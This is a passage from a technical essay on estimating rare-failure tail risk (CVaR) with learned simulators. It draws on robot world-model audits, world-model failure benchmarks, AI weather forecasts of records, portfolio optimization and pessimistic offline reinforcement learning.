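Deng and colleagues treat the most extreme tail levels separately. When alpha is no larger than p_min, the smallest positive transition probability in the environment, the CVaR at each step is the value of the worst possible next state. The agent then only needs to see each possible next state at least once, without estimating its probability. This takes about SA/p_min samples, up to logarithmic factors, and their lower bound has the same form.

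For the robot, p_min is 1 in 10,000. If the engineers treat its 100 positions as separate states, they need about 76,000 samples from each, or 7.6 million in total, to be 95% sure of seeing a fall at every position. If they know that the chance of a fall is the same everywhere, they can pool the positions, and 30,000 samples are enough to see at least one fall with the same confidence. But at such an extreme tail level, the agent treats a route with a tiny chance of a fall the same as one with a large chance.

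### Data from people and policies that avoid danger

Outside a laboratory, engineers can rarely choose which states to sample. Their data come from a policy meant to perform a task and usually to avoid accidents. In all these formulas, n is therefore the number of visits to the dangerous state, not the length of the log.

Suppose the robot falls only at puddles. One move in 100 crosses a puddle, and one crossing in 100 ends in a fall, so the overall chance is still 1 in 10,000 per move. A million moves contain about 10,000 crossings and 100 falls, enough to estimate the risk of a crossing to within about 10%. Now suppose a careful operator collects the data and crosses a puddle only once in 10,000 moves. A million moves then contain about 100 crossings, and the chance that none of them ends in a fall is 37%.

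The engineers then use the model to judge a shorter route that crosses one puddle per trip. The route's true CVaR at 0.02 is 0.5, but if the careful operator's log contains no fall, the CVaR computed from the model is 0. Applying the rule of three to all one million moves gives a fall chance of at most 3 in a million. This bound is valid for the operator's own way of driving, but not for the new route. Applying the rule to only the 100 crossings gives a fall chance of at most 3% per crossing, so the CVaR could be as high as 1.

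Even the number of visits can overstate how much data there is if the visits aren't independent. Suppose the floor is slippery on one day in 100, and the robot falls on 1% of its moves on those days and never on other days. At 1,000 moves a day, a 50-day log contains 50,000 moves. There is about a 60% chance that none of those days is slippery and the log contains no falls. The rule of three, which assumes the moves are independent, then gives an upper bound of 0.6 falls per 10,000 moves, below the true average of 1 per 10,000. The 95% bound is therefore wrong in about 60% of such logs, because the risk varies by day and each log covers only 50 days.

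Driving has the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) define the curse as the combination of very rare critical events and the very large number of variables needed to describe a traffic scene. They point out that the problem gets worse as cars become safer, because safer cars produce fewer dangerous situations to learn from. Driving logs also lack the collisions that safety drivers prevented by taking over.

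Liu and Feng estimate that evaluating a self-driving car in ordinary traffic takes hundreds of millions of miles. By the rule of three, a company would have to drive 300 million miles without a particular kind of crash to show with 95% confidence that it happens less than once per 100 million miles. Data for safety-critical perception tasks is also imbalanced. Common objects can outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while existing rebalancing methods usually handle ratios below 1,000 to one.

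Liu and Feng also prove that rare events make training noisy. A neural network usually learns by gradient descent, which adjusts its parameters after each small random batch of examples. Suppose that critical examples make up a fraction P of the data, and that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average but have individual contributions as large as those of critical examples. The variance of the gradient is then at least 1/P times what it would be if training used only the critical examples' contributions, or at least 10,000 times when P is 1 in 10,000. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential because they measure rarity by the negative logarithm of P.

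This result concerns noise in training, which is a separate problem from a lack of data. Selecting the critical examples reduces the noise, but a log without falls has no critical examples to select. The theorem also doesn't fit a network that has to learn how often falls happen, because safe moves then do contribute to the average gradient. At the correct probability, their many small contributions cancel the few large ones from falls. If the network were trained only on falls, its estimate of the probability of a fall would rise to 1. The theorem better fits Liu and Feng's own application, in which a network learns to steer background vehicles to challenge the car under test.

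All of these counts assume that a learner can learn about a state only by visiting it. Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive in less than 100 hours, so drivers must get most of their knowledge of danger from elsewhere. A neural network can also use data from similar states to predict what happens in one it has seldom seen, so its estimate of a rare failure depends on which states it treats as similar.

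## How do trained simulators represent failures they have seldom or never seen?

A transition model built from counts assigns probability 0 to any failure missing from its data. A neural network makes predictions even for states missing from its training data, and the probability it assigns to an unrecorded failure depends on the loss function, the form of the network's output, and how the network generalizes from similar states. These factors may hardly affect ordinary predictions, yet they can move an estimated failure probability from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

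### Rare events in the training loss

Engineers usually train a probabilistic simulator by maximum likelihood, which barely penalizes errors in the probability of a rare event. If the network estimates a walking robot's chance of falling at 1 in 100,000 per move when the true chance is 1 in 10,000, its expected log-likelihood is only about 0.00014 nats (natural-log units) per move below the best possible value. The network must also predict the rest of the robot's next state, and a 1.2% error in the standard deviation of a single normally distributed sensor reading lowers the expected log-likelihood by about the same amount. A walking robot can have dozens of such readings, and every recorded move helps the network improve its predictions of them, whereas only a recorded fall raises its estimate of the risk of falling.

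Testing on held-out data often doesn't reveal the error either. A held-out log of 10,000 moves has a 37% chance of containing no falls, and on such a log a model that gives falls zero probability scores higher than the correct model.

Some simulators output a single predicted state instead of a distribution. If engineers train them on squared error, the best prediction is the mean of the possible next states. Suppose a robot's body is 50 cm above the ground after a safe move and at ground level after a fall, and one move in 10,000 ends in a fall. The best prediction is then 49.995 cm, which matches neither outcome. A simulator that computes each step from such predictions never produces a fall.

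A simulator can lose its randomness even if it does output a distribution. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined the released code of the Robotic World Model (RWM), a learned simulator for a four-legged walking robot. For each recorded value y, the training code draws a random sample from the predicted distribution and takes its squared distance from y. If the distribution has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected loss is

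(μ − y)² + σ².

This loss is smallest at σ = 0, whatever the data. On artificial data with noise of a known size, training with this loss gave a standard deviation 22 times too small, while training with a likelihood gave nearly the right one. In the released model, the predicted standard deviations were 1,827 times smaller than the actual one-step prediction errors. Rollouts sampled from these distributions with the same starting state and commands are almost identical, so their CVaR is close to their mean at every tail level.

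Engineers can also train a model to predict only what a planner needs, such as rewards and expected future values, as in the game-playing system MuZero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that such models may omit safety-relevant facts or alternative outcomes. For the robot, a model of this kind could replace the small chance of a fall with a small certain loss, just under 0.0001 at every move. These losses add up to 0.00995 over the trip, so the expected loss is exactly right, both at the start and from every later position. But the loss no longer varies between trips, so the CVaR at alpha 0.01 is 0.00995 instead of 0.995.

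### Outputs with thin tails

Most networks that predict a distribution for a continuous quantity use a normal distribution, which has thin tails. Suppose the quantity actually follows a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. Even with unlimited data, fitting the normal distribution by maximum likelihood only gives it the correct mean and standard deviation. The table compares the fitted normal distribution with the true one.

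| Standard deviations above the mean | True probability of a larger value | Probability in the model | True value divided by model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.0069 | 0.00135 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.0016 | 0.00000029 | 5,650 |

The model is slightly too cautious at two standard deviations but wrong by a factor of several thousand at five, so a check on fairly ordinary errors would miss the larger problem.

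Singh observed a milder version of this pattern when rescaling RWM's uncertainty estimates with one multiplier for each prediction horizon. The rescaling brought the share of outcomes within one standard deviation close to the 68% expected under a normal distribution. At 100 steps, however, only 84% of outcomes were within two standard deviations, rather than the expected 95%. Singh attributes the difference to heavy-tailed errors, which no single multiplier can correct.

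Other simulators feed normally distributed noise through a network, which can stretch it into a different shape. The network can stretch the noise further if its output changes more steeply with the noise. With one noise variable and a slope of at most K, an output t above its central value requires a noise value of at least t/K, so the output's tail is no heavier than that of a normal distribution with standard deviation K.

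To match the t-distribution at five standard deviations, the network has to turn a noise value of 2.94 into an output of 5. At 20 standard deviations, it has to turn 4.04 into 20. The slope must therefore keep increasing, and the network can learn how fast only from recorded values that far out, unless someone builds in an assumption.

Many networks also predict each part of the next state separately, with its own mean and variance. This can hide failures that occur only when several values are unusual at once. Suppose a robot tips over when its forward lean and its forward speed, each measured in standard deviations from its mean, add up to more than 5.26. The probability is 0.0001 if the two are independent and 0.0035, or 35 times as high, if their correlation is 0.9. Checking each quantity separately would not reveal the difference.

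The network predicts lean and speed independently at each step. This is the same mistake the engineers make when they treat the warehouse's safeguards as independent and overlook the power cut. Rollouts recover part of the dependence, because the lean predicted at one step affects the speed predicted at the next. But they don't recover the effect of a cause that the state leaves out, such as a gust of wind that changes both at once.

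### A walking robot and a log without falls

RWM simulates ANYmal D, a robot with four legs and 12 motorized joints. The model reads the last 32 states and joint commands, predicts the 45 numbers that describe the next state, and continues from its own predictions. Policy training uses imagined trajectories of 100 steps, or two seconds. A second network predicts foot contacts and the end of an episode, so its predictions determine what counts as a fall in the simulator.

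The RWM team released a recording of 10,000 rows, or 200 seconds of simulated trotting, in which the robot never falls. Singh trained new simulators on this recording, trained policies inside them, and ran the policies in a separate physics simulator. With the policies from three of these learned simulators, the robot fell in all 80 physics episodes. Inside the learned simulators, it fell under the same policies in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes, or about one.

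The recording contained no falls because it came from a policy that walked well, but falls weren't rare for the policies being tested. Errors that accumulate in a rollout until the imagined robot no longer moves like the real one can't fully explain the gap. When Singh gave the learned simulators the true history before real falls, they still predicted a fall within 0.2 seconds in only 0% to 12% of cases. RWM's own released model, which probably had far more training data, missed all eight real falls in the same test. The policies had also moved far outside the recorded states, which training inside a model encourages.

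A different network produced the opposite error. Singh used the same recording to train a version with five output heads, which are final layers that each make a separate prediction. In its rollouts, the robot fell in every episode by about step 17. Of the two policies trained in this learned simulator, one fell every time in physics, and the other stood still and never fell. A recording without falls can therefore lead to a failure probability near 0 or near 1, and an engineer can learn little about the policy from either figure.

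A larger and more varied dataset didn't fix the problem. Singh generated 6 million transitions in the physics simulator. About a quarter came from earlier policies, many of which fell often, and another fifth involved heavy noise or random motion. The learned simulator trained on these data predicted short stretches of movement accurately. But a policy that fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in the physics simulator fell in 15.5% of episodes in the learned one, and in 26.6% after the learned simulator had twice as much training. Singh traces some of its problems to badly scaled inputs and to training that covered only about a tenth of the data, so better training might help. Still, the learned simulator's short-range accuracy did not reveal that it overstated falls more than tenfold.

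A follow-up to RWM uses the disagreement between five heads to estimate the model's epistemic uncertainty. At 100 steps, Singh found that this disagreement ranked predictions well by their actual error, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a calibrated estimate. To reach 68%, an engineer would have to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps. These figures are for the released model, which may have been trained on the recording used to test it, so the results could be worse on new data.

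The five heads disagree too little partly because each shares 89% of its parameters with the others. The released code also averages their predictions after every step and feeds the average back to all of them, which keeps them from diverging. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage rose from 4.6% to 33%. Engineers can use disagreement between heads to find the least reliable rollouts, but they can't treat it as the epsilon in a bound on CVaR.

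Singh worked alone, studied one robot with one gait, and built the physics simulator by hand. The recording also holds about 0.13% of the amount of data reported for RWM. The rebuilt simulators are therefore a fair test of what happens when engineers train a simulator on a short log of good behavior and then use it to predict falls, but not of RWM at full scale.

### Video world models near the point of failure

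Video world models learn from much larger and more varied data, which often includes failures. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robot policies fail in these models in the same way as in a reference environment, which was a conventional simulator or, for two tasks, a real humanoid robot. In each test, the policy chose actions from generated images, and the world model generated the next images from those actions.

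The main comparison covers seven world models and 20 two-armed tasks, with five policies and 50 reference runs of each policy on each task. Annotators sorted failures into planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution failures, such as dropping the right one. On average, the world models' frequencies for these failures were off by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points. Repeating the runs in the reference simulator changed the frequencies by only 6.1 points, so chance explains little of the error.

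The world models also produced failures at the wrong stages of a task. In a task where the robot has to arrange blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of reference runs and while placing a block in 16%. In the world model DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. This matters for CVaR when some failures are worse than others. A robot that fails to pick up a glass loses a few seconds, but one that drops it while setting it down may break it. A model could therefore predict the correct success rate and still get the CVaR badly wrong.

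Another part of the benchmark examined small changes to the scene that sharply reduce success. The researchers moved, turned or resized an object and looked for neighboring conditions whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points in ten runs. They selected 60 such pairs and measured the success rates again with new random seeds. In 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%), the world model understated the change. In one pair, turning a bottle another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 points.

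Some of this comes from how the pairs were selected. A model can't overstate a drop from 100% to 0%, and any random error in its predictions will tend to make a very large difference look smaller. But selection can't explain the size of the errors. Averaged over each type of scene change, the models misjudged the difference in success rates by 46 to 72 percentage points, while a second run of the reference simulator differed from the first by at most 2.

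If a learned model predicts that a policy will usually succeed in a condition where it actually fails, a safety test inside that model would probably miss the danger. For example, if the policy always fails when a bottle lies at a certain angle, and this happens on 1% of trips, its failure probability is at least 1%, and those failures make up the worst 1% of outcomes. A model that predicts 80% success at that angle would put their contribution to the failure probability at only 0.2%.

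Zhang and colleagues didn't measure failures that are rare for a given policy and condition, and 10 or 50 runs would be too few to do so. Labeling errors would also distort estimates of rare failures. Two AI systems judged whether each video showed a success, and an expert settled their disagreements. In an audit of videos on which the systems agreed, human judges gave the same verdict 97% of the time. If 3% of successful rollouts were mislabeled as failures, a policy with a true failure probability of 1% would appear to fail about 4% of the time.

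### Record-breaking weather

AI weather models are learned simulators of the atmosphere that typically advance several hours per step. They provide a much larger test of prediction beyond past experience because researchers can train them on decades of global data, test them on new records every year, and compare them with physics-based forecasts.

Early studies raised the concern that AI weather models depend on conditions well represented in their training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) cites one by Sun and colleagues on severe tropical cyclones and another by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues on record-breaking weather. The second study tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on heat, cold and wind that broke local records from 1979 to 2017. The models predicted too few records and made them too mild, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin.

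Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the record* that this doesn't prove the three models can't extrapolate. Each model outputs a single forecast, and a model trained on squared error predicts the average of the possible futures. If researchers look only at days that turned out extreme, even a perfect forecast of the average is too mild.

Even the best possible single-number forecast can be too low on days that break a heat record, and its error grows with the margin above the record. Suppose that, given everything a forecaster could know, tomorrow's temperature is normally distributed with a mean of 35 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. The best single forecast is the mean, 35 °C. On the 0.6% of such days that break the record, the temperature averages 40.65 °C, so the forecast is 5.65 °C too low on average. On days above 42 °C, it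 is 7.5 °C too low on average.

A better test measures the probability a model gives to a new record. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI systems, each of which produces many possible forecasts, with the leading physics-based system of the same kind, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They used forecasts of weather over land in 2022, made two to ten days ahead, and took the records to beat from 1979–2021. The scores covered all cases, so both missed records and false alarms counted.

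The AI systems predicted record heat and cold better than the physics-based system at almost every forecast length, even when temperatures went far beyond the old record. For heat, their advantage grew as temperatures exceeded the old record by more, partly because the physics-based system predicted extreme records too often. For wind, their advantage shrank as the records became more extreme.

A better score doesn't guarantee correct probabilities, and Van Velthoven and colleagues warn that the total predicted probability of records can still be too high or too low. Some of the improvements in score came mainly from cases in which no record fell. One of their scores is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in 10,000 every day. Always forecasting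 0 gives an average score of 0.0001, and the correct forecast gives 0.00009999. As with log-likelihood, a model can leave out the event and score almost as well.

The evidence on predicted probabilities of extreme heat is also encouraging. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports that probabilistic AI models predict the frequency and intensity of extremes well, and miss far fewer records than the physics-based system. The contrast with the earlier models is consistent with the explanation that the form of the output matters. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that models aimed at the mean or median predict records much less often than a physics-based model, although all the models contain similar amounts of information about extremes.

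*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) likewise finds that AI models have more potential accuracy than physics-based ones on record-breaking events, where potential accuracy is how accurate a forecast could be after a statistical correction of its systematic errors. This correction requires comparing forecasts with recorded extremes, which are plentiful in weather archives. The robot's engineers have no recorded falls, so they can't correct their model this way.

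A new heat record also differs from the robot's first fall because it is a more extreme version of something the model has seen many times. A temperature that breaks the record in one place is ordinary in another. Models may have more trouble with events that are unusual in kind. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better than physics-based models overall, but did poorly on the sudden turns that a few of them make. Newer systems may do better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* tested three probabilistic models on 178 tropical cyclones and found that those in operational use improve forecasts in several respects, but this doesn't show whether they predict sudden turns better.

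Weather forecasters have another advantage over engineers who estimate a robot's tail risk, because a forecast starts from the observed atmosphere, which may already contain the beginnings of a heat wave. To estimate the risk of a whole trip, a simulator has to generate the dangerous situation itself, and at the right frequency. A model could accurately predict what happens once a robot starts to slip, but still simulate slips only a tenth as often as they really occur.

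### Imagined failures and policy rankings

Some learned simulators can produce failures that resemble real ones. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet, a video world model for robot arms. Although Prophet was fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations, it generated realistic failures, such as an arm that stops short of its target or drifts away after touching an object.

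A plausible reason is that these failures consist of familiar transitions. If the arm stops too early, the object stays where it is, and the training data include many objects that stay still. Prophet's earlier training data, more than 31 million trajectories sampled from several robot datasets, may also have included failures.

This is good evidence that a model can generate a failure that is missing from the demonstrations for that task. But the researchers present these failures as example images and don't compare their frequencies with those of real failures. Robot policies trained with Prophet succeeded 24 to 30 percentage points more often on real robots, so the rollouts were useful for learning. However, a policy can learn to avoid a bad grasp even if the simulator produces that grasp ten times too often, while an estimate of that failure's probability would be ten times too high.

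Researchers more often test world models by comparing policies' success rates in the model and in reality. WorldFailBench notes that several groups have reported good agreement, but it found weaker agreement in its own tests. For each task, it correlated the success rates of five policies in each of seven world models with their success rates in a reference simulator. The average correlation ranged from −0.307 to 0.597 across the models, compared with 0.942 between two runs of the reference simulator.

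Even a perfect correlation would allow large errors in the failure probabilities. Suppose three policies fail on 40%, 20% and 10% of real trips, but on only 20%, 10% and 5% of modeled trips. The model halves every failure probability, yet the correlation between the true and modeled success rates is 1. It would also be 1 if the model subtracted the same number of percentage points from every failure probability. An engineer could use this model to pick the best of the three policies, but one who has to keep failures below 6% would wrongly accept the third.

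Typical ranking tests also use too few runs to compare policies that seldom fail. In 50 runs, a policy with a failure probability of 1% has a 61% chance of showing no failures, and a policy with a failure probability of 0.01% has a 99.5% chance. The test will usually rate them as equal, although one fails 100 times as often. Adding much worse policies to the comparison can produce a high correlation without making this difference easier to detect.

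Success rates can also rank policies in the opposite order to CVaR. Suppose one policy scratches a table on 10% of trips, with loss 0.1, and another destroys the robot on 1% of trips, with loss 1. The second has the higher success rate, 99% against 90%, but its CVaR at alpha 0.01 is worse, 1 against 0.1.

Singh encountered the same lack of rare events when comparing simulators instead of policies. Singh ranked 19 versions of RWM by how well robots walked after training in each one. Running a trusted policy inside each version predicted this ranking well. The policy's tracking reward and the disagreement between the heads had rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.84 with the walking scores. Imagined falls were too rare in every version to help predict the ranking. The test may also have measured mainly how far each version had moved from the original model.

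Ranking a fixed set of policies in a simulator is also easier than training a new policy in it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, that a learned simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for optimizing them if the optimization can exploit its errors.

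## Does choosing a policy inside the model make the error worse?

Choosing a policy inside a learned model usually makes the error worse, because the search favors policies whose risk the model understates. The risk estimate for the chosen policy is then too low on average, even if the estimate for each individual policy is correct on average.

Suppose a robot can take any of 20 routes to its destination. Each route fails on 1 trip in 1,000, with a loss of 1, and engineers have recorded 1,000 trips on each. The probability that a route's log contains no failures is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. On average, about seven of the 20 logs therefore contain no failures, and the probability that at least one contains none is 99.99%. An optimizer that minimizes the model's CVaR picks a route with no recorded failures. The model's CVaR for that route is 0 at every tail level, but its true CVaR at 0.01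 is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1.

If the engineers had picked a route before looking at the logs, its estimated failure rate would have been right on average. The bias comes from picking the lowest estimate. Let C_i be the true CVaR of policy i and Ĉ_i an unbiased estimate of it. Then

E[min Ĉ_i] ≤ min C_i ≤ true CVaR of the chosen policy.

The left inequality holds because the lowest estimate is never above any particular estimate, and the right inequality holds because no policy can beat the best policy.

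So far the mistake doesn't affect the outcome, since all the routes are equally risky. But suppose one of them fails on only 1 trip in 10,000. Its log has a 0.90 probability of containing no failures, but about seven of the other logs contain none either. The optimizer can't distinguish these routes, so it picks the safest one only about one time in eight.

Uneven data can make the choice even worse. One route might fail on 1 trip in 1,000 and have 10,000 recorded trips, while another fails on 1 trip in 100 and has only 50. The first route's log almost certainly contains failures, but the second's has a 61% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the optimizer picks the second route, even though it is ten times as dangerous.

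A policy that makes several decisions gives the optimizer many more chances to find an error. Suppose a trip has ten sections with 20 options in each, every option fails 1 time in 1,000, and the log covers each option 1,000 times. The optimizer can almost always choose options with no recorded failures for all ten sections. The model then estimates the trip's failure probability as 0, but the true probability is about 1%, and the true CVaR at 0.01 is 0.996.

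Errors that all policies share, such as a model that halves every failure rate, don't have this effect.

### Why the tail suffers more than the mean

Minimizing an estimated mean causes the same kind of bias, but usually a smaller one, because every recorded outcome contributes to the estimate. Suppose a courier chooses among 20 routes. Each route's daily lateness is normally distributed with mean 100 minutes and standard deviation 10 minutes, and the log covers 1,000 days for each route. The lowest of 20 independent, normally distributed estimates is on average 1.87 standard errors too low. The standard error of the mean is 0.32 minutes, so the chosen route's estimate is about 0.6 minutes too low. CVaR at 0.01 depends mainly on the ten worst days, and its standard error is about 4.6 times as large, so the chosen route's CVaR estimate is about 2.7 minutes too low.

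In the example with 20 failing routes, the optimizer also understates the mean loss, but only by 0.001, which is a hundredth of the CVaR error. If the mean includes travel time or energy use, an error that small will rarely change which route the optimizer picks.

### Portfolios that look safe

Researchers in finance measured this effect early, because investors often choose portfolios from short price histories. In *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009) simulated monthly returns of five stock indices from a normal distribution fitted to 25 years of data. For each of 50 simulated histories, they found the portfolio with the lowest estimated CVaR at tail level 0.01, then computed its true CVaR from the known distribution. They did the same for the portfolio with the lowest estimated variance. The table gives the range of results as percentages of the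 amount invested.

| Months of data | Lowest-CVaR portfolio: estimated CVaR | Lowest-CVaR portfolio: true CVaR | Lowest-variance portfolio: true CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.65–3.80 | 4.65–7.23 | 4.65–5.60 |
| 200 | 3.14–4.94 | 4.66–6.57 | 4.63–4.81 |
| 400 | 3.77–4.97 | 4.64–5.62 | 4.63–4.72 |

With 50 months of data, even the highest CVaR estimate was below the lowest true CVaR. The worst 1% of 50 months is half a month, so the optimizer was minimizing the loss in the worst month. Minimizing the variance, which uses all 50 months, gave a lower true CVaR in most cases.

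Sample estimates of CVaR tend to be too low even for a fixed portfolio, so selection explains only part of the gap. To separate the two effects, Lim and colleagues also estimated the CVaR of randomly drawn portfolios. Those estimates were only slightly too low, and optimization made the understatement clearly worse.

The errors grew when they added a 5% chance per month of a crash that hits all five indices. They required an expected return of 0.4% per month and assumed the investor knows the true expected returns. With 50 months of data, the chosen portfolios had estimated CVaRs of 10.5% to 49.6% and true CVaRs of 27.4% to 106.1%. Losses can exceed 100% because the portfolios may include short positions, which are bets that a price will fall. Portfolios chosen to minimize variance instead had true CVaRs of 27.2% to 29.9%.

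Minimizing CVaR can work better than minimizing variance when there is enough data. In another simulated market, where crash losses followed a power law, 400 months were enough. The lowest-CVaR portfolios had true CVaRs of 9.9% to 11.8%, compared with 9.8% to 15.8% for the lowest-variance ones. But 400 months is 33 years, and financial analysts seldom use data more than five years old. The published version, *Conditional value‐at‐risk in portfolio optimization* (2011), concludes that optimization magnifies estimation errors and that heavier tails make the problem worse.

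Caccioli, Kondor and Papp (2015), in *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, calculated how much data is needed to choose a large portfolio of independent assets with normally distributed returns. They measured how far the chosen portfolio's true CVaR exceeds the lowest achievable CVaR. At a tail level of 0.025, which banking regulators had proposed, keeping this excess to 10% takes 35 observations per asset, and keeping it to 5% takes 72. A portfolio of 100 assets would therefore need 3,500 days of returns (about 14 years) for the 10% limit, or 7,200 days (about 29 years) for the 5% limit.

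Using a less extreme tail helps less than the larger share of data would suggest. At a tail level of 0.3, the optimizer uses 12 times as large a share of the data, but limiting the excess to 10% still takes 14 observations per asset.

With fewer than about two observations per asset at the 0.025 level, the problem of minimizing estimated CVaR typically has no solution, because some combination of assets happens to have made money in every recorded period. Buying ever more of that combination, funded by selling other assets short, lowers the estimated CVaR without limit. As the number of observations per asset falls towards this threshold, the estimated CVaR of the portfolio with the lowest estimate falls to zero, while its true CVaR grows without bound. Caccioli and colleagues observe that the estimate is therefore most misleading when the portfolio looks safest.

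This breakdown doesn't happen with robots, because they can't take a route a negative number of times. A ban on short positions likewise prevents it in portfolios. But risk is still understated, as the 20 routes show.

An investor who knows the form of the return distribution needs less data. With 100 assets, fitting a normal distribution to normally distributed returns reduces the number of observations needed for a 10% excess from 3,500 to about 680. But in *Contour map of estimation error for Expected Shortfall*, Kondor, Caccioli and colleagues (2015) call relying on this in real markets a dangerous illusion, because the tails there are heavier and just as hard to estimate as CVaR.

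Other researchers changed the optimization to favor portfolios with more reliable estimates. El Karoui, Lim and Vahn penalize portfolios whose estimated mean and CVaR have a large variance (*Estimation error reduction in portfolio optimization with Conditional Value-at-Risk*, 2011). Gotoh, Shinozaki and Takeda trace the problem to the small number of scenarios behind each estimate (*Robust portfolio techniques for mitigating the fragility of CVaR minimization*, 2013). They use robust optimization, which guards against the worst case within a set of possible errors. Reinforcement learning uses versions of both ideas.

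### Penalties for uncertainty

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try new actions to check its model. It can therefore choose actions that look good only because of the model's errors, which researchers call model exploitation. Some of these errors come from chance variation in the recordings, but the agent can also move into states that the recordings don't cover. Better predictions don't reliably prevent bad policies. Singh found that 18 fine-tuned copies of a learned simulator all predicted better than the original, yet policies trained in 13 of them failed.

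A common remedy is to penalize actions where the model is uncertain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes two well-known methods. MOPO subtracts a multiple of the model's uncertainty from the reward, and MOReL builds a pessimistic MDP that discourages the agent from leaving familiar states. For losses, the penalized version is

penalized loss = c(s, a) + λ · u(s, a),

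where u measures the uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the earlier choice between a route with 50 recorded trips and one with 10,000, let u be 1/√n for a route with n trips. The penalty is then 0.141λ for the dangerous route and 0.01λ for the safer one. If the dangerous route has no recorded failures, any λ above about 0.008 makes the safer route look better. The penalty doesn't change the ranking of the 20 routes with equal amounts of data, because it raises all their estimates equally.

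MOPO-style methods usually compute u from the disagreement within an ensemble, which can also fail to detect a risk missing from the data. Suppose engineers fit several count-based models to random resamples of the same log. If the log contains no failures, neither does any resample, so every model estimates a failure probability of 0 and the penalty is also 0. Neural networks' predictions may differ more because training starts from different random parameters, but they won't necessarily differ about the missing failure.

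*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping every failure probability that gives the data a likelihood of at least a fixed fraction of the maximum. For n trips without a failure and a fraction of 0.05, this allows any failure probability up to about 3/n, the same limit as the rule of three. For one of the 20 routes with a clean log, the limit is 0.003, so the pessimistic CVaR at 0.01 is 0.3 instead of 0.

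One test of the method used a small driving task in which a shortcut crosses three hazardous cells and ends in a crash on about 27% of drives. A planner that minimized CVaR using the estimated probabilities took the shortcut whenever the data contained no crash. The planner that used the wider set of probabilities never crashed, however few observations it had of the hazard. But the detour was always the right choice, so the test couldn't show whether the method is too cautious when a shortcut is safe.

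Selection can also make a pessimistic estimate too low. If the 20 routes each failed on 4 trips in 1,000, a log of 1,000 trips would contain no failures only 2% of the time, so the limit of 0.003 would rarely be wrong for a route picked in advance. But at least one of the 20 logs would be clean 31% of the time, and the optimizer would pick a route with a clean log. To cover all 20 routes together with 95% confidence, the limit for a clean log has to rise to about 0.006.

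### Caution about luck and about the model

*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) uses a single mechanism to guard against both bad luck and model error. At each step of a rollout, the method samples several next states from an ensemble of models and gives more weight to those with low value. If the models disagree, some of the sampled states are likely to be bad, so the agent learns to avoid actions with uncertain results, whether the uncertainty comes from chance or from model error.

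If the models' predictions are normal and the loss changes linearly with the next state, the one-step CVaR at 0.1 is

mean loss + 1.755 · K · √(σ_A² + σ_E²).

Here σ_A is the environment's own randomness, σ_E is the disagreement between models, and K is how steeply the loss changes with the state. In a noisy environment, disagreement adds little, so with σ_A at 2 and σ_E at 1, it raises the added caution by only 12%. An agent could therefore give little weight to model error where outcomes already vary a lot. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that the variance across an ensemble mixes the two kinds of uncertainty.

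Rigter and colleagues tested their method on a task where an agent must exchange 100 units of currency before a deadline while the exchange rate varies randomly. The table gives average returns, so higher is better.

| Version | Worst 10% of runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.0 | 78.8 |
| Without risk-aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 |
| With one model instead of an ensemble | 61.3 | 80.1 |

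Risk-aversion doubled the return in the worst runs and reduced the average return by about a fifth. But a single model did almost as well as the ensemble, so most of the gain on this task came from caution about the exchange rate. Robot benchmarks without random disturbances give better evidence of protection against model error, because gains there can't come from avoiding bad luck. On several of the datasets from those benchmarks, training diverged when the researchers removed the risk-aversion.

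RAMBO, a method that trains against an adversarial model but doesn't aim to reduce risk, came close to the full method on a simulated HIV treatment task, with a return of 52.5 in the worst 10% of runs compared with 53.9. The full method did badly on some datasets that mixed good and mediocre behavior. On a walking task with strong disturbances, it scored 10.8 in the worst runs, while a simpler method without a learned model scored 60.2.

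These results also depend on tuning. For most of the methods, including their own, Rigter and colleagues chose settings such as the strength of risk aversion by running policies in the real test environment. Engineers who can't safely try out policies would have to choose these settings another way. The worst 10% of runs are also a poor guide to failures that happen once in 10,000 trips.

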